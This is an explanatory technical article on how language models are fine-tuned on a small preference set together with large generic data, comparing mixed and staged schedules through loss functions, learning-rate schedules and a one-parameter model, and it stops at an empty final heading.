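# Mixed and staged fine-tuning when high-quality preference data is scarce

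## How a model is trained on several datasets

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller datasets so that it answers questions, follows instructions and behaves as people want.

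Those smaller datasets differ greatly in size and quality. A developer may have a few thousand examples that skilled people made with care, and a million more collected cheaply from the web or from other models. Preference data, in the broad sense, are examples that record what people want from a model: pairs of answers with the better one marked, or answers written to show the behaviour they want. Generic data are the larger, cheaper set. A developer can use both throughout a single run (mixed training), or train in successive phases, usually with the small set last (staged training). Some researchers argue that mixing makes too little use of the small set.

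### From web text to preferences

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The model learns to predict each token of ordinary documents from the tokens before it. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. For example, according to the RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about Germany and Italy.

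Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token. For example, one SFT item could pair the question "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "The capital of France is Paris."

Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In an example from the same textbook, Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt is a request for a short poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The preferred poem follows this rule, and the rejected one, which opens "In circles bright", does not. The preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one, not good in any absolute sense.

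In the original method, developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs. Recipes in 2026 have more parts (several developers train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one) but still generally begin with SFT.

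### Why good preference data is scarce

A model can generate candidate answers on demand for almost nothing. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) notes that judging between them is slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while a label from a frontier model costs less than one cent. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000.

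*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an example of careful labelling. It contains 40,476 comparisons, which makes it one of the largest recent human-labelled sets that anyone can download. More than 6,400 annotators worked on it, with three to five judging each item, and those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree. The team discarded any item for which an annotator found neither answer valid. For each remaining item, they kept the three judgements that agreed best, and dropped the item if even those were far apart. At Lambert's prices, three to five judgements on each surviving item would cost between about $120,000 and $2 million. Tülu 3's set of a million pairs, labelled by models, is about 25 times as large.

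Besides being expensive, preference labels lose value as models change, because comparisons seem to work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Answers that people write for SFT don't have this problem. Reasonable annotators also disagree, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that some reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model labels have little noise but are systematically biased. Academic comparisons often find the two about equally useful, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

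### The loss functions

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on an example. For SFT the loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to $y_t$. The loss is a sum because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions* sets out, and the logarithm turns a product into a sum. A token given probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Pretraining applies the same formula to every token of a document. In SFT, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers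 rather than questions.

Comparisons need a different formula. Let $s(x, y)$ be the score that a reward model gives to answer $y$, and let $y^+$ and $y^-$ be the preferred and rejected answers. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the first beats the second:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x,y^+)}}{e^{s(x,y^+)} + e^{s(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

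Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. The loss for training a reward model is $-\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)$, averaged over the pairs.

DPO follows from this in three moves, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out. They start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on preferences: a high average score, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a fixed reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it. The best possible model under that goal gives each answer a probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives

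$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, $Z$ cancels. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

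At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly have the largest effect on the update. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, and Lambert describes a common side effect in which the probabilities of both answers fall, with the rejected answer's falling faster.

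### Steps, batches and learning rates

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\, g_k$$

where $g_k$ is the average gradient over a batch, the group of examples that the developer processes together at step $k$, and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (Adam and other common optimisers also rescale the gradient.) An epoch is one pass through a dataset. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used batches of 256 prompts in fine-tuning. At that size a set of 5,000 examples yields only about 20 steps per epoch.

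Developers vary the learning rate during a run according to a schedule. It usually starts with a warm-up, in which the rate rises linearly from zero to its peak, because large early gradients can make training unstable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 to 200 steps as a typical warm-up for SFT. One epoch on those 5,000 examples would end before such a warm-up did, so a stage that small needs smaller batches, several epochs or a shorter warm-up.

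After the warm-up, a cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly until the end of the run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. Wen (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, observed that the loss stays high through the stable phase and drops sharply during the decay. The final loss also depends on the length of the decay. In *IMU-1* (2026), a project on training small models cheaply, a decay over the last 20% of the run matched the cosine schedule's training loss of 3.125, while decays over the last 10% and 30% ended at 3.234 and 3.172.

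Teams running large pretraining projects favor this schedule because they can begin the decay whenever they choose, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). They can also change the data at that point. In one experiment, *WSM* (2025) started with a model trained on 7 trillion tokens and ran the decay on 100 billion tokens of high-quality text. This is staged training, though most people would still call it pretraining. Introducing the best data during the decay makes it harder to test the effect of data order, because lowering the learning rate reduces the loss by itself.

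A model trained on a small dataset can overfit, which means it learns the quirks of its training examples, so its loss on them keeps falling while its loss on new examples of the same kind rises. Lambert reports that reward models overfit so easily that developers usually train them for a single epoch. A model trained in stages can also forget, losing what it learned in an earlier stage as it trains in a later one. Once the batches no longer include the earlier data, no gradient preserves the old skill, and updates that suit the new data can undo it. A developer needs new examples like those in the small dataset to detect overfitting, and tests of the earlier material to detect forgetting.

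### The mixing ratio

Suppose the small dataset holds $n$ examples and the generic one holds $N$. To fill each place in a batch, take a random example from the small set with probability $r$, and otherwise one from the generic set. The mixing ratio is this $r$, the share of training examples that come from the small set. (Developers also count it in tokens, which gives a different figure if answers in one set run longer.) Write $L_{\text{small}}$ and $L_{\text{gen}}$ for the average losses on the two sets. The average gradient at each place in the batch is then

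$$r\,\nabla L_{\text{small}} + (1-r)\,\nabla L_{\text{gen}} = \nabla\big[\, r L_{\text{small}} + (1-r) L_{\text{gen}} \,\big]$$

because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Sampling the small set with probability $r$ therefore pushes the model, on average, exactly as weighting its loss by $r$ would.

Sampling batches from pooled datasets matches weighting their losses only on average. If a developer pools 5,000 careful examples with a million generic ones, the careful share $r$ is about 0.5%, and roughly 28% of batches of 256 contain no careful examples. Computing both losses at every step and weighting them gives the same average gradient with less variation between steps. With Adam the match is only approximate, since the optimiser rescales each gradient by the size of recent ones.

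Upweighting raises $r$ above this natural share. The developer can bring the 5,000 examples up to 20% of the mixture, while still using each generic example once, by repeating each of the 5,000 examples 50 times or multiplying their loss by 50. Repetition can cause overfitting, and multiplying the loss makes a few training steps very large. A 20% share is realistic, as *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training reward models on written human critiques, uses 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with a critique.

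### One loss or two

So far both datasets have used the same loss, as when someone adds expert answers to ordinary instruction data, or human labels to model labels for a reward model. The examples have the same form, the same code processes them, and $r$ fully describes the mixture.

Mixing SFT data with preference pairs is different from mixing datasets of the same type, although discussions of "mixing" often treat the two as the same. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses separate notation for SFT data, which have one answer per prompt, and preference data, which have two. A joint run has to minimise a combined loss such as $\lambda L_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{SFT}}$, and the weight $\lambda$ has no natural value. Equal numbers of SFT examples and preference pairs can have very unequal influence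 on the model, because their gradients are scaled differently. The DPO gradient is multiplied by $\beta$ and by a second factor that starts at 0.5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier for the first pairs is 0.05. SFT gradients have neither factor, and their size depends on whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens.

DPO also needs a reference model, usually the model produced by SFT, which doesn't exist yet if SFT and DPO start together. Where no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference by training on the preferred answers alone. The same method can turn any preference set into SFT data, but it discards the rejected answers. A result about mixing datasets under one loss may therefore not apply to mixing SFT with DPO, and vice versa.

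### Four schedules

Most comparisons of mixed and staged training involve one of four schedules, which differ in how $r$ changes over the run. The table applies each to 5,000 careful examples and a million generic ones. Replay means keeping some generic data in a later stage that uses mainly the small set, to guard against forgetting.

| Schedule | Mixing ratio over the run | Example |
|---|---|---|
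| Mixed | constant, at the natural share | 0.5% throughout; one pass over the small set |
| Mixed with upweighting | constant, above the natural share | 20% throughout; 50 passes over the small set |
| Staged | 0, then 100% | a million generic examples, then the 5,000 |
| Staged with replay | 0, then high but below 100% | a million generic examples, then the 5,000 plus 1,250 generic ones |

A fair comparison between staged training and a plain mixture uses the same number of passes over the small dataset and accounts for the learning rate. If the staged run makes ten passes over the small dataset and the mixture makes one, the runs differ in both the order of the data and the amount of training on that dataset, and either could explain a better result.

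## Why a small preference set may count for little in a mixture

The case for staged training rests on the claim that a few thousand preference examples hardly affect a model that trains on a million generic ones at the same time. No single paper seems to have originated the argument, but researchers have stated most of its steps separately, and this section puts them together.

1. **Preference data is scarce and informative.** Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, call human preference labels costly to collect. Raschka, in *Why Preference Tuning After SFT*, argues that a preferred answer next to a slightly wordier rejected one reveals more about the desired length than a single target answer does.
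2. **Generic data is plentiful and predictable.** Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, describe text in which syntax and common phrases vastly outnumber the tokens that matter.
3. **A joint run follows the average gradient.** Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, set this out for reinforcement learning on several tasks, where the tasks with the largest gradients dominate the average.
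4. **So the model fits the generic data and the preferences barely register.** The nearest published statement is from Shen and colleagues, who write that easy tokens "drown out" rare and critical ones. They mean tokens within one SFT dataset, though, not two datasets.
5. **Developers should therefore train on the preferences separately and last.** Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used this order for models that judge answers. They trained first on large public sources such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, and then on small preference sets.

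Askell and colleagues found that the public data let the model learn more from each example in the small set. That is a good reason to use both datasets, but it doesn't show that mixing them would have been worse. The argument is weakest at step 4, which doesn't follow from the first three without further assumptions.

### What a 0.5% share amounts to

Suppose a developer pools 5,000 preference examples with 995,000 generic ones, all under the same loss, and trains for one epoch in batches of 200, which takes 5,000 steps. One epoch on the preference set alone would take 25 steps. The mixing ratio $r$ is 0.5%, so a batch contains one preference example on average. Repeating the preference set 20 times raises $r$ to about 9% (100,000 out of 1,095,000).

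| Schedule | Steps | Preference examples per batch | $r$ | Steps × $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5% | 25 |
| Mixed, small set repeated 20 times | 5,475 | 18 | 9% | 500 |
| Staged | 4,975, then 25 | 0, then 200 | 0, then 100% | 25 |

The last column is the total weight on the small set, measured in full steps. It is the same for the mixed and staged runs. Each preference example contributes 1/200 of one step's gradient wherever it falls in the run, so at a constant learning rate mixing doesn't reduce the small set's total pull on the parameters. (With Adam this is again only approximate.)

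The mixed run differs by adding 199 generic examples for each preference example. The model can still learn the preferences about as well as it would from the preference data alone if the generic examples move the parameters in unrelated directions. Generic examples that move them in the opposite direction can cancel out the effect of the preference data.

Example counts also don't reflect differences in gradient size. Wu and colleagues sampled three mathematics tasks equally often while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Squared gradients for basic arithmetic were up to 33 times as large as those for the other tasks, which is like giving arithmetic a learning rate 5.7 times higher. Yet after the first half of training, arithmetic showed the smallest gains of the three. When the team sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, the average test score fell in five of six comparisons.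 A larger gradient gives a task more influence over the update, but doesn't necessarily make the update more useful. The team tested only reinforcement learning, so the same imbalance may not arise in SFT.

### Surprising examples pull harder

Another way to put the first two steps is that preference data is "high-entropy" and generic data is "low-entropy". "High-entropy" could mean that the model predicts the preference examples poorly, that the examples are varied, or that their labels are noisy, and each of these affects training differently.

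Take surprise first. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$. If the target token is $y$, the gradient of the loss on those scores is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p_v - 1 & \text{if } v = y \\ p_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The target token, with probability $p_y$, contributes $1-p_y$ to the gradient's total size. The other tokens' probabilities sum to $1-p_y$, so together they contribute the same amount. The total is therefore $2(1-p_y)$, as Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) derive in *GAW-PO*. A target with probability 0.99 gives a gradient of size 0.02, and one with probability 0.01 gives 1.98, 99 times as large.

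This works against step 4. Suppose every generic token had probability 0.99, every preference token had probability 0.01, and all answers were the same length. A preference set that made up 0.5% of the examples would then supply about a third of the total gradient size, or about 91% if each preference example were repeated 20 times. Real datasets are far less extreme, and the gradient on the parameters also depends on how the scores respond to each parameter. Still, if preference tokens have lower probability than generic ones, 0.5% probably understates the preference set's influence.

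Researchers often worry that surprising tokens have too much influence. Dutulescu and colleagues needed an average gradient direction for each preferred answer. They divided every token's gradient by $2(1-p)$ to stop a few surprising tokens from determining that direction. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) addresses the same problem in reinforcement learning.

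Shen and colleagues nevertheless write that easy tokens have much larger expected gradients than hard ones. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for individual tokens. It could be true of totals, because the gradient sizes of a thousand tokens at probability 0.99 add up to 20, compared with 1.98 for one hard token. But once the model gives those thousand tokens probability 0.999, their total is only 2, so predictable data loses most of its effect on the gradient as the model learns it. Generic text that nobody could predict, such as the next name in a news story, keeps producing large gradients, but these mostly cancel out across examples once the model has learned how often each name occurs.

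### Noisy labels carry less information

Noise also raises entropy, but it makes data less informative. A label that marks the better of two answers has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. If labels are right 75% of the time, and either answer is equally likely to be the better one, each label carries

$$1 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

At that rate, 5,000 labels hold about 940 bits, or less than 120 bytes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Beren, 2026) describes a similar gap between pretraining, which has a loss on every token, and reinforcement learning, which often has one binary reward for a very long answer. Beren asks why reinforcement learning works well anyway. A low bit count evidently doesn't rule out a large change in behaviour, perhaps because a few bits are enough to select among things the model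 can already do.

A pair can also be surprising because its label is wrong. In DPO, the gradient for a pair is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the answer labelled "preferred". If the model correctly favours one answer by a margin of 3, a correct label gives a factor of 0.05, while a wrong label gives 0.95, about 20 times as much. Repeating the small set, or giving it its own stage, also repeats its labelling errors.

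The loss function affects how much harm this does. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that pairs of nearly equal quality can destabilise training under a preference loss but remain useful under SFT, which ignores the comparison. Its method, MixDPO, trains on pairs in order from easy to hard and applies SFT to the hard ones.

Correctly labelled pairs can still be uninformative. Guo and colleagues measured how much a model's preference probabilities vary across pairs of answers to the same prompt. They proved that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" produces near-identical answers and therefore a weak gradient, while "How to hack a computer?" can produce anything from a refusal to instructions. On one public dataset, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance worked better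 than training on all of them. Step 1 therefore holds for some preference data at most, and a developer may gain more by choosing better pairs than by changing when the model sees them.

### Varied examples partly cancel

If a dataset covers many different preferences, its gradients point in many directions and partly cancel when averaged. Suppose each example's gradient has length 1 and the average cosine similarity between two of them is $c$. The average gradient over a large set then has length of about $\sqrt{c}$, so a similarity of 0.04 gives a length of only 0.2. A varied preference set may therefore have less influence than its size suggests, which supports step 4. But the same cancellation happens when the model trains on that set alone, so it isn't a reason to prefer staging.

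It is not clear that diluting a small preference set in a mixture is a problem. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) trained models on four types of preference, including attitudes to risk and to time. Training on 1,000 examples of one type gave the best score on that type but generalised poorly to the others. Training on all four gave slightly lower scores on each type but a better balance across them.

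### Surprise is not the same as useful signal

Two fine-tuning methods from 2026 distinguish the probability of the target token from the entropy of the model's prediction, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, which measures how spread out the prediction is. The target can have low probability because the model is unsure what comes next or because it is confident in a different token.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second case a "confident conflict". For example, a model that would write "ball" might have to learn "truncated icosahedron". They argue that these tokens cause most forgetting, because fitting them takes large updates that overwrite what the model learned earlier. Their method gives confident conflicts little weight by multiplying each token's loss by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely candidates, scaled from 0 to 1.

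Ordinary SFT on 19,000 mathematics answers raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average mathematics score from 68.3 to 69.4, but lowered its general score from 81.1 to 76.5. Entropy weighting prevented most of this forgetting, with a general score of 80.1, and still raised the mathematics score to 69.3. However, discarding the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy lowered the mathematics score to 65.6, below its starting point. Some of the tokens that cause forgetting also seem to be needed for learning the task.

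The paper that proposes the method warns against using it to override a model's existing beliefs. But preference data is often used for that purpose, for example when a developer wants the model to refuse a request that it would confidently comply with.

Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, treat confident conflicts in nearly the opposite way. Their example is the answer "The answer is, umm essentially 5". The model is very uncertain at the point where "umm" appears, and learning this filler is useless. "Essentially" may be improbable only because "basically" would do as well. But if the model confidently expects 6 and the right answer is 5, the error is critical and should lead to a large update.

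Their method, RankTuner, compares the target's actual rank $R$ among the model's candidates with the rank $\bar R$ to expect if the token were drawn from the model's own prediction. The weight is

$$2^{f(\bar R) - f(R)}, \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{\log_2(x+1)}$$

A target that ranks fifth gets a weight of 1.46 if the expected rank is 1.1, and 0.90 if it is 20. In a test with inserted noise, the 10% of tokens with the highest weights included 55% of the noise under entropy weighting, 40% under probability weighting and 26% under RankTuner.

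The same paper tested the effect of emphasising surprising tokens in training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 65.1% of problems on a standard mathematics benchmark before training and 54.8% after ordinary SFT. With OverTone, which gives extra weight to tokens the model currently gets wrong, it solved only 35.6%. With DFT, which weights tokens by their probability and so plays down surprising ones, it solved 70.9%. RankTuner reached 72.4%, but in the mathematics runs it also multiplied the weights by probability, as DFT does, and this probably explains much of its advantage over SFT.

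All these results concern tokens within a single dataset, mostly in mathematics. If they also hold for mixtures of datasets, a small, surprising preference set will affect training, but some of that effect will come from noise or arbitrary wording.

### When the argument could hold

**The datasets conflict.** Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. Suppose both datasets have the same kinds of question, the generic answers are all long, the preferred ones are all short, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. A model that fits the mixture as well as possible gives a short answer 0.5% of the time, or 9% if the preferred data is repeated 20 times, no matter how long it trains. Quadratic losses similarly settle at a weighted average of the two optima. A final stage on the small set alone would push the frequency of short answers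 towards 100%. Step 4 is correct in this case, although deleting the long answers would also solve the problem.

*DCRM* (2025) found a similar pattern in preference pairs. Models learned desired differences between preferred and rejected answers in proportion to how often those differences appeared in the training set. Order may hardly matter when sources are more compatible. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) trained models on several preference sources, either one after another or pooled, with the same data and settings. The resulting models disagreed on only 1.3% to 3.0% of new pairs. But every source was preference data, so this is weak evidence about a small preference set mixed with generic examples.

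**The model lacks capacity.** A model too small to fit all its training data reduces its average loss most by fitting what is common. It may learn almost nothing from a rare source, as happens with biographies mixed into web text. Learning preferences about tone or length probably takes much less capacity than learning thousands of separate facts, so this problem seems less likely when fine-tuning a large model.

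**The run is too short.** If the developer can run only 500 steps, the mixed run reaches about 500 of the 5,000 preference examples. Raising $r$ to 5% would let it use all of them, as would a staged run with 475 steps on generic data followed by 25 on preferences. A short run is therefore a reason to upweight the small set, and to put it last only if upweighting fails.

**The learning rate has already decayed.** *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun et al., 2025) points out that the learning rate acts as a hidden weight on each example. When a mixture is trained with a cosine schedule that falls to zero, preference examples in the second half of the run get less than a quarter of the weight of those in the first half. A separate stage with a fresh learning rate would restore their influence.

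If the small preference set came last and the learning rate weren't reset, the set would have almost no effect, and mixing it in would work much better. Under the same cosine schedule, the learning rate averages about 0.002% of its peak over the final 25 of 5,000 steps, compared with 50% over the whole run.

Pretraining experiments show a milder version of this. Luo and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens. With a constant learning rate, ordering the text from worst to best clearly beat shuffling it, but the advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower value. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding curated data in the last 10% of training helped under a warmup-stable-decay schedule but slightly hurt under a cosine one.

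*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that the best time to introduce mathematical text depended on the learning rate schedule. Its largest set of experiments started with a 630-million-parameter model trained on web text and added a fixed amount of mathematical text during a further 21 billion tokens of training. When the learning rate decayed throughout, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but at a constant rate, saving it for the end was better. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps.

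Developers normally give a fine-tuning stage its own warm-up and decay, so they avoid the worst case.

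## Mixed and two-stage training in a simple mathematical model

A model with a single parameter is enough to show when a 0.5% share matters. Call the parameter $\theta$. Suppose the generic loss is lowest at $\theta = A$, the preference loss is lowest at $\theta = B$, and both are quadratic with the same curvature $h$, which sets how steeply a loss rises on either side of its minimum:

$$L_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{h}{2}(\theta - A)^2, \qquad L_{\text{small}} = \tfrac{h}{2}(\theta - B)^2$$

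For example, $\theta$ could control the length of answers, with long answers at $A$ and short ones at $B$.

### When the datasets conflict

With mixing ratio $r$ and learning rate $\eta$, the average step of a mixed run is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta h\,\big[\theta_k - (A + r(B-A))\big]$$

so the run settles a fraction $r$ of the way from $A$ to $B$. At $r = 0.005$ that is 0.5% of the way, and the preference loss is still 99% of its value at $A$. Longer training doesn't help. If $\eta h = 0.1$, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and a run of 5,000 steps has practically arrived after the first 50.

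A staged run reaches $A$ on generic data and then trains for one epoch (25 steps) on preference data alone. The fraction of the distance to $B$ that remains is $0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$, so $\theta$ moves about 93% of the way. The preference loss falls to 0.5% of its value at $A$, while the generic loss rises from zero to about 86% of its value at $B$. This is a simple case of forgetting, which can also happen when DPO follows SFT. Stopping after seven steps would move $\theta$ 52% of the way to $B$ and raise the generic loss to 27% of its value there.

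The preference set has the same total weight in both runs, but generic examples keep undoing its effect in the mixed run. A push towards $B$ loses half its effect within seven steps, so the final position depends mostly on the last few dozen steps. The last 25 steps include about 25 preference examples in the mixed run and all 5,000 in the staged run.

### When the generic data has no bearing on the parameter

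Now suppose the generic loss is the same for every value of $\theta$. A generic example no longer moves $\theta$ at all, and a mixed step closes a fraction $\eta h r = 0.0005$ of the gap to $B$. After 5,000 steps the remaining gap is

$$(1 - 0.0005)^{5000} \approx 0.08$$

so the mixed run goes about 92% of the way, almost the same as the staged run's 93%. Dilution makes each step 200 times weaker, but there are 200 times as many steps. In this model, then, dilution does harm only where the datasets conflict.

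At such a small share, even a weak conflict is enough. If the two curvatures differ, the mixed run settles at

$$\frac{r\,h_{\text{small}}}{r\,h_{\text{small}} + (1-r)\,h_{\text{gen}}}$$

of the way from $A$ to $B$. A generic loss with only 1/200 of the preference loss's curvature therefore stops the mixed run halfway. The practical difficulty is that developers rarely know which aspects of behaviour their generic data affects slightly.

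### A larger mixing ratio reaches the same point

When the curvatures are equal, a mixed run settles a fraction $r$ of the way to $B$. Setting $r$ to 0.93 therefore brings it to the same point as the 25-step second stage, with the same two losses.

| Schedule | Distance from $A$ to $B$, datasets in conflict | Preference loss (share of its value at $A$) | Generic loss (share of its value at $B$) | Distance if the generic loss is flat |
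|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, $r$ = 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.0025% | 92% |
| Mixed, $r$ = 9% | 9% | 83% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Mixed, $r$ = 93% | 93% | 0.5% | 86% | 100% |
| Staged, 25 final steps | 93% | 0.5% | 86% | 93% |

The same is true with more than one parameter if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). Minimising a weighted sum of the two losses with the right weight can then reach any of the best trade-offs between them, so staging can match the best mixture but can't beat it on both losses.

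Two-stage training can also do worse than mixing. Suppose two parameters have $\eta h$ of 0.1 and 0.01, each with its own $A$ and $B$ the same distance apart. After 25 steps on preference data, the first has moved 93% of the way from $A$ to $B$ and the second only 22%, which leaves 6.0% of the original preference loss. A mixture with $r = 0.89$ moves both parameters 89% of the way. It ends with the same generic loss but only 1.3% of the original preference loss.

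A short second stage is close to mixed training. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) shows that, for linear regression on a sequence of tasks, stopping gradient descent early on a new task is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty. In the one-parameter example, the generic loss is itself a penalty on the squared distance from $A$, and 25 second-stage steps correspond to giving it a weight of about 0.08 relative to the preference loss.

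If the second stage runs until it converges, the first has no effect on the final result. Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, point out that with convex losses in general, the end point depends only on the last portion of data. In their model, ordering examples from easy to hard sped up learning when each example was used once. When networks were trained to convergence, the ordering had no effect unless they added a penalty to keep each phase close to the previous phase's solution.

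### Where order could still matter

Any advantage from order itself must therefore come from something the quadratic example leaves out. Overfitting is the most obvious candidate. A 5,000-step mixed run at $r = 0.93$ makes about 186 passes over the preference set and uses only 72,000 of the 995,000 generic examples. The staged run reaches the same point with one pass over each dataset. Repetition does no harm in the quadratic example, but a real model would probably start to memorise the preference set long before the 186th pass.

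Random variation between batches also affects the final $\theta$. Suppose the generic loss is flat, but every batch still gives $\theta$ a random push of the same typical size. Only preference examples pull $\theta$ back towards $B$, reducing the accumulated error. By the end of training, the variance of this error is about 32 times as large in the mixed run as in the staged one, even though the average values of $\theta$ are nearly equal. If generic batches don't push $\theta$ at random, the two variances are about the same.

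*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* includes a theory built on the first of these assumptions. In this theory, some features matter to both datasets and others to only one, and each training step adds noise to every feature. The theory reproduces the paper's experimental finding that saving all the scarce data for the end is best when the learning rate is constant, but not when it decays strongly. With a decaying rate, and under further assumptions, the best schedule for a long run starts with only generic data, then mixes in a rising share of the scarce data, and ends with only scarce data.

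*Straight to Zero* (2025) reports a related pattern in language models trained with a learning rate that fell linearly to zero. Their loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end of training, so the very last steps may be a poor place for the best data.

Even when datasets don't conflict, their order can matter if they differ in label noise. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analysed regression on clean and noisy labels that share the same best solution. With a constant batch size and learning rate, the clean labels belong at the end, because errors from earlier steps have time to fade. But larger batches also average out noise, and if the batch size grows along a particular optimal curve, the position of the clean labels makes no difference. A developer may therefore be able to get the same benefit as putting clean labels last by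 changing the batch size instead.

The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so the path a model takes during training can determine where it ends up. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, proved that order can make a large difference on parity tasks, in which a network must determine whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are negative. In one regime, a two-layer network that saw the easier, sparse inputs first learned such a task in fewer steps than networks trained on the same examples in random order. This result concerns training on easy examples before hard ones, though, and a small preference set isn't necessarily harder than generic data. Saglietti and colleagues also note that experiments have found no clear sign that networks retain the benefit of an earlier phase.

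Limited capacity is the remaining possibility, because with a single parameter there is nothing to crowd out.

### Strong model collapse

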